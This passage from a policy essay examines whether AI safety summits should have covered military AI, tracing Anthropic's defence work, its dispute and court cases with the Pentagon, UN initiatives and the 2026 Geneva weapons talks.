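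Those who concluded that the summits should cover military AI had other reasons. Megivern's 2024 commentary for Defense Priorities relied on Lavender. Mathlouthi asked for "dedicated spaces" at future AI summits because of Gaza. Khlaaf and Myers West want military systems at the forefront of the AI safety discussion, which "remains silent" on them, according to the AI Now Institute's *Safety and War*. But they address their demands to policymakers, defence officials and global governance bodies in general, and do not argue about the summits' agenda.

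### Claude as a test case

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and, less than six months later, offered Claude to US defence agencies through Palantir. If the argument that the summits could no longer leave out military AI applies to any model, it should apply to Claude.

A summit limited to civilian AI could still examine questions about Claude that matter whoever the customers are, such as whether the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon and how well Anthropic protects the model's weights from theft. But it would exclude defence uses, so it would have no reason to ask how often Claude makes mistakes when summarising intelligence, whether a hurried analyst would notice them, or how Anthropic enforces its ban on weapons work when Claude runs on a classified network.

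Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general tests of a model can't show that it is safe for military work, because safety depends on the setting. If they are right, the omission matters. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on general puzzles does not show that it is fit for gathering intelligence or for command and control.

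Anthropic and Palantir offered reassurance that officials would still make the decisions. At the Military Talks, according to Tilenni, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, warned that the line between AI suggestions in intelligence work and AI decisions in command was blurring, which made human control harder to maintain. He was speaking of military AI in general, not of Claude, but his warning is a reason to be cautious about such reassurances.

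The conclusion holds for Claude, but not quite for the reason given in the argument. Anthropic's June 2024 policy had no general ban on military customers to lift, although intelligence agencies needed an exception for some of their work. Under the Seoul commitments, which are not limited to civilian use, developers should already consider "foreseeable use and misuse". The Paris hosts could therefore have asked Anthropic about its defence customers without amending the commitments.

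Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet pointed out in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the summit's official programme gave developers no slot to report on their Seoul commitments. Claude's military use was not discussed there, nor was the rest of what Anthropic had promised in Seoul.

Another difficulty is that the Seoul procedure lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, which Khlaaf and Myers West object to. They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. In Starr's approach, a democratic society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and technical experts only measure the risk. Engineers must then show that a system stays below the agreed threshold.

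Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate such thresholds with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for critical systems. At the lowest level, a safety function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. They complain that developers' safety frameworks contain no comparable figures, only undefined terms such as "large-scale catastrophe".

If a future summit simply extended the Seoul procedure to military uses, Anthropic would decide how many deaths from Claude's errors were acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West give good reasons both to discuss military AI and to avoid settling the matter with another voluntary pledge by developers.

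### The case for leaving it out

The reasons given for the summits' civilian scope did not include company policies. The British hosts gave no reason for leaving defence out, outside observers explained it by pointing to other forums and to China, and the Paris footnote cited only precedent. When developers loosened their limits on military use, they removed nothing the hosts had said they relied on. This is a good argument against the view that the developers' turn to defence work undid the original decision. It does not show that the scope still suits the subject, because governments can depend on an assumption without stating it.

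Other forums were also addressing more military uses of AI. In December 2024, less than two months before the Paris summit, the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, a category that includes much of what the Geneva talks leave out. France's reply discussed planning, logistics, intelligence, cyber defence and training as well as weapons.

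But only 31 member states sent the secretary-general submissions on military AI, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe "a clear separation" within the UN between military and civilian AI. A model that serves both kinds of customer therefore comes up in two sets of discussions, neither of which is responsible for the whole of it. The UN exercise asked for views and did not seek commitments from developers.

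Campos and Touzet offer a historical reason to think that civilian talks can help with military risks. In 1955 governments held a conference in Geneva where experts shared technical knowledge about the safe civilian use of nuclear technology. According to Campos and Touzet, this drew attention to nuclear safety and led to an international forum on nuclear governance in the middle of the Cold War. Talking about civilian benefits helped technical experts from rival governments begin productive discussions of both civilian and military risks.

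Campos and Touzet wanted to rescue the discussion of safety, preferably by splitting future summits into one track on frontier AI and another on its public benefits. If that failed, they favoured a new forum modelled on the nuclear precedent. They were not replying to calls to discuss military AI at the summits, but the precedent does suggest that a civilian agenda need not be an evasion.

The comparison is imperfect because governments controlled the most important nuclear knowledge in 1955, whereas private companies now hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI. It also depends on experts discussing safety in technical detail, and Campos and Touzet complained mainly that the Paris hosts had sidelined such discussion.

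A more practical worry is that military topics would drive governments away. In Paris, 62 states backed the summit's civilian statement, but fewer than half as many backed the weapons declaration produced at the same summit. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher, told ThePrint after the 2026 REAIM summit that even a non-binding text on military AI can make governments uneasy.

The comparison is only suggestive. The United States and Britain refused to sign the main, civilian statement too, so leaving out military AI did not guarantee agreement. China signed that statement despite the weapons declaration, which suggests that hosts can put military AI in a separate text and still get governments that dislike it to sign the main one, though perhaps only because those governments can ignore the separate text.

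Including military AI on a summit's agenda might also encourage it. Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people often mistakenly treat the shift of AI into national security as inevitable. Leicht was writing about AI strategy, not summit agendas, but Kak and Myers West's complaint about Paris shows how the problem could arise at a summit, where a session on military AI can as easily market the technology as examine it.

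### Three meanings of "untenable"

Someone who calls the civilian-only agenda untenable might mean that it is inaccurate, that governments can't sustain it politically, or that it is wrong. The developers' turn to defence work supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Of the charges against leaving out military AI, the developers' turn to defence work best supports the charge of inaccuracy. By February 2025 armed forces could use several of the leading models with their developers' approval, so it was out of date to describe frontier AI as a civilian technology. The Paris footnote, however, only limited what the statement covered and made no claim about who used the models. It described the statement's scope accurately, but that scope was a poor guide to the technology.

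There was little sign in early 2025 that leaving military AI off the summit's main agenda was politically unsustainable. France kept it off days after Google's announcement, and dozens of governments signed the summit statement. Britain mentioned national security when it refused to sign, but it was not asking for defence to be included, and had itself left defence out at Bletchley. The Military Talks and the weapons declaration do show that France felt some need to deal with the subject, and they allowed it to do so without changing the main agenda.

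Most of the critics' case concerns the moral question of whether the scope was wrong. Schaake wrote that the decision not to regulate military AI "has a human price", and Mathlouthi's objection is similar. If they are right, it was already wrong to leave military AI out in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. The developers' changes raise a narrower issue of responsibility, because companies that had made safety promises at one summit were now supplying armed forces or had given themselves more freedom to do so. Governments had a chance in Paris to ask them about it in public.

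## What happened to developers and summits after Paris, 2025–2026

In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four had signed the Seoul commitments. The contracts gave Anthropic and OpenAI direct agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic had previously reached defence agencies through Palantir, and OpenAI's best-known defence project had been its partnership with the weapons maker Anduril.

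The awards fit the new administration's policy. In its AI Action Plan, issued the same month, the White House promised to cut AI regulation and wrote that the country must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026 SIPRI yearbook).

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down within eight months. The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's later account of the dispute.

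In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", a finding that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier's products. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

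Amodei refused to back down because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. There is a decent case for that position, since elected governments, not software suppliers, answer for what their armies do.

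How much protection a lawful-use limit offers depends on what the law forbids, which is disputed for autonomous weapons. In the Geneva talks in 2025, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implies a requirement for human control and judgment. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, the United States regarded control and judgment as useful guidance for complying with the law, but not as legal requirements in themselves. On the American reading, a contract that allows every lawful use could allow a weapon that picks its own targets, provided that it met the other rules of war, such as distinguishing combatants from civilians. Anthropic's clause would have prohibited such a weapon under either reading of the law.

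By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had announced seven agreements with AI companies for work on its classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave it short of suppliers. The agreements permit "lawful operational use". They may contain other safeguards, but this phrase is close to the legal test that Heidy Khlaaf criticised in January 2024, when OpenAI deleted its ban on military use.

Hegseth's order also makes developers' published rules a less reliable guide to what armies do with the models. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's usage policy still banned weapons work, but a developer can agree different terms with a government customer, as Anthropic's policy expressly allowed in 2024.

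### The courts divide

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. According to Huamani, the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on the use of AI.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, beyond the Pentagon's authority and unconstitutional, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered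 by a 2018 procurement law.

Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary. This concern differs from a dispute over contract terms because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests wherever it is deployed, whereas a usage policy only sets out what customers may do.

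When Anthropic first offered Claude through Palantir, a critic complained that the company could not enforce its limits on a classified network it could not inspect. The Pentagon later feared that Anthropic might enforce them too effectively. Both concerns are reasonable, because Anthropic may be unable to see what an analyst asks Claude, but it still decides how to train Claude before the analyst uses it.

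The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work, which would include the kind of work Anthropic had taken on through Palantir. The 180 days ended on 2 September, but Huamani's report indicates that the Pentagon was still removing Claude at the time of the judgment. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering "all options, including further review".

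The majority decided that the Pentagon had enough evidence to exclude a supplier. It did not have to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and the case did not depend on anything Anthropic had promised at an AI summit. The Seoul commitments, which do not mention governments as customers, would have been little help to either side.

### The UN draws the same line

While the Pentagon was signing contracts with civilian developers, the United Nations was setting up two new bodies whose mandates cover only non-military AI. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote the terms of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

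The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in early 2026. The panel reports on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI but does not recommend policy. The Global Dialogue brings together governments and others to discuss subjects such as open-source models, transparency and human oversight. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. The day before, it had told the Security Council that global governance would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of AI.

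The restriction matters less for the panel than for the dialogue. If the panel reports that language models invent facts or are easy to manipulate, armies can use that finding just as hospitals can. But the panel would have no reason to study how those faults affect targeting decisions, and governments in the Global Dialogue would have no mandate to discuss how to deal with those effects.

A separate resolution dealt with military AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had published a report on the subject in June 2025, drawing on submissions from governments and others. The governments wanted more discussion of AI that directly supports combat and of national rules to make private companies comply with international law. Guterres recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" for military AI.

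On 1 December 2025 the Assembly took a step towards one by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to companies and researchers as well as states. This included the people who build the models more than the weapons talks usually do. But the exchanges were for sharing views on Guterres's report, so a developer that attended would not have been asked to promise anything.

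The Netherlands and South Korea, which had founded the REAIM summits, sponsored the resolution, and Britain and France were among the 66 co-sponsors. Britain, South Korea and France, the hosts of the first three AI summits, thus all backed a UN discussion of military AI after keeping the subject off the main agendas of their own meetings. They seem to have left it out because they preferred to handle it elsewhere, not because they were indifferent to it.

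The UN also scheduled the talks separately, planning the exchanges on military AI for June 2026 and a meeting of the Global Dialogue for July, both in Geneva.

Civilian rules for the developers also became more detailed without covering armies. In 2025 the European Union issued a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess four risks by default:

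- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- humans losing the ability to control, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed by January 2026, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties. The list is a longer version of the one Britain drew up for Bletchley, and it also omits ordinary military use of a model.

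### Where civilian and military policy did meet

The European Union nevertheless combined civilian and military AI in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025. The strategy aims to get companies and public bodies to use AI more, and it names defence as one of 11 priority sectors. The European Commission wants to speed up the development of AI for command and control and for "situational awareness", meaning a commander's picture of what is happening, and to have highly secure computing capacity for defence. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin call this combination a departure from the EU's traditional separation of civilian and military AI.

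The strategy is a counter-example to only part of the pattern. It promotes the use of military AI and sets no limits on it. The same is true of the American action plan, which covers the armed forces in its section on innovation. Both governments treated civilian and military AI as one subject when promoting AI, but the EU's legal restrictions still did not apply to defence.

This lends some support to Kak and Myers West's complaint about the prominence of military AI in Paris. If a future summit took up defence, its hosts would have to ask developers explicitly about errors, limits and monitoring.

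### Fewer signatures for REAIM

In February 2026 governments held the third REAIM summit in Spain and the fourth AI summit in New Delhi. Spain had planned to host REAIM in September 2025.

Published counts differ on whether 35 or 39 states endorsed the REAIM text, but both figures are well below the roughly 60 that backed its predecessor, the blueprint, in Seoul in 2024. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the new text.

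This weakens the argument that the AI summits could safely leave military AI to other forums, because REAIM was the forum best suited to the uses that the weapons talks leave out. But an AI summit would not necessarily have done better. Washington's objections were not limited to one venue, and after declining to sign a voluntary text on military AI in Spain, it had little reason to sign one in New Delhi.

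The United States also changed its position on autonomous weapon systems. It voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on them in 2024 but against it in 2025, when the resolution still passed by 164 votes to 6. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin attribute the shift partly to the change of administration.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The weapons talks in Geneva reached their deadline in November 2026. The group of governmental experts had been working since 2024 under a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating from the group's draft.

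Many states favoured a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and limits on all others. Most also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. States still disagreed about which weapons to ban and what counts as an autonomous weapon. Several governments wanted the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, while most thought selecting a target already includes identifying it.

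The states that belong to the weapons convention met for a five-day review conference on 16 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because all 128 parties must agree, the supporters had to keep weakening their proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account by a supporter of a treaty, traces the changes:

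1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know quite what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night this became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then without one.
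4. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the verb and the prohibitions. The final text allows two more years of talks and does not settle the legal status of any new rules.

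Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, called the result a significant achievement and evidence that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". Løvold considers it a failure, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that the delay put civilians at risk. The critics have the stronger case, but the outcome is slightly better than Løvold's account suggests, because the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to elaborate the instrument itself. Russia or the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028, and neither has given any sign of wanting one.

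Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did outside the UN with the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a new process. Such a process could produce stronger rules, but states that oppose them could decline to join.

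The outcome also matters for the Pentagon's contracts. A binding rule on human control would have set a clearer limit on "any lawful use" for the states that accepted it. Without one, the United States can keep insisting that its suppliers permit any lawful use while disputing in Geneva how much the law requires.

### Plans for 2027

The next AI summit is due in Geneva in 2027, where the weapons talks are continuing. Switzerland co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI, and a Swiss diplomat chaired the review conference, so the country is well placed to connect the summit with the weapons talks.

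Separately, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Andy Burnham stated the main principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November.

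Taken literally, that would apply to weapons and go further than anything agreed at the Geneva talks. But Burnham probably wasn't referring to weapons. The statement accompanied his appearance before a parliamentary committee that day, and the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he was answering a question about companies using AI to improve AI. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked it, also asked how Britain would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks by criminals and "our adversaries". As at Bletchley, the concerns were losing control of AI and hostile use of it.

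Defence has at least come up alongside the G20 plan. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham used his first speech to the UN, in September 2026, to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and to push for global rules on AI. It is unclear from the name whether the partnership is for the armed forces or for protecting civilian infrastructure. Donald Trump rejects the kind of global rules Burnham wants, so Britain may struggle to get American support for the compact even if it leaves out military AI.
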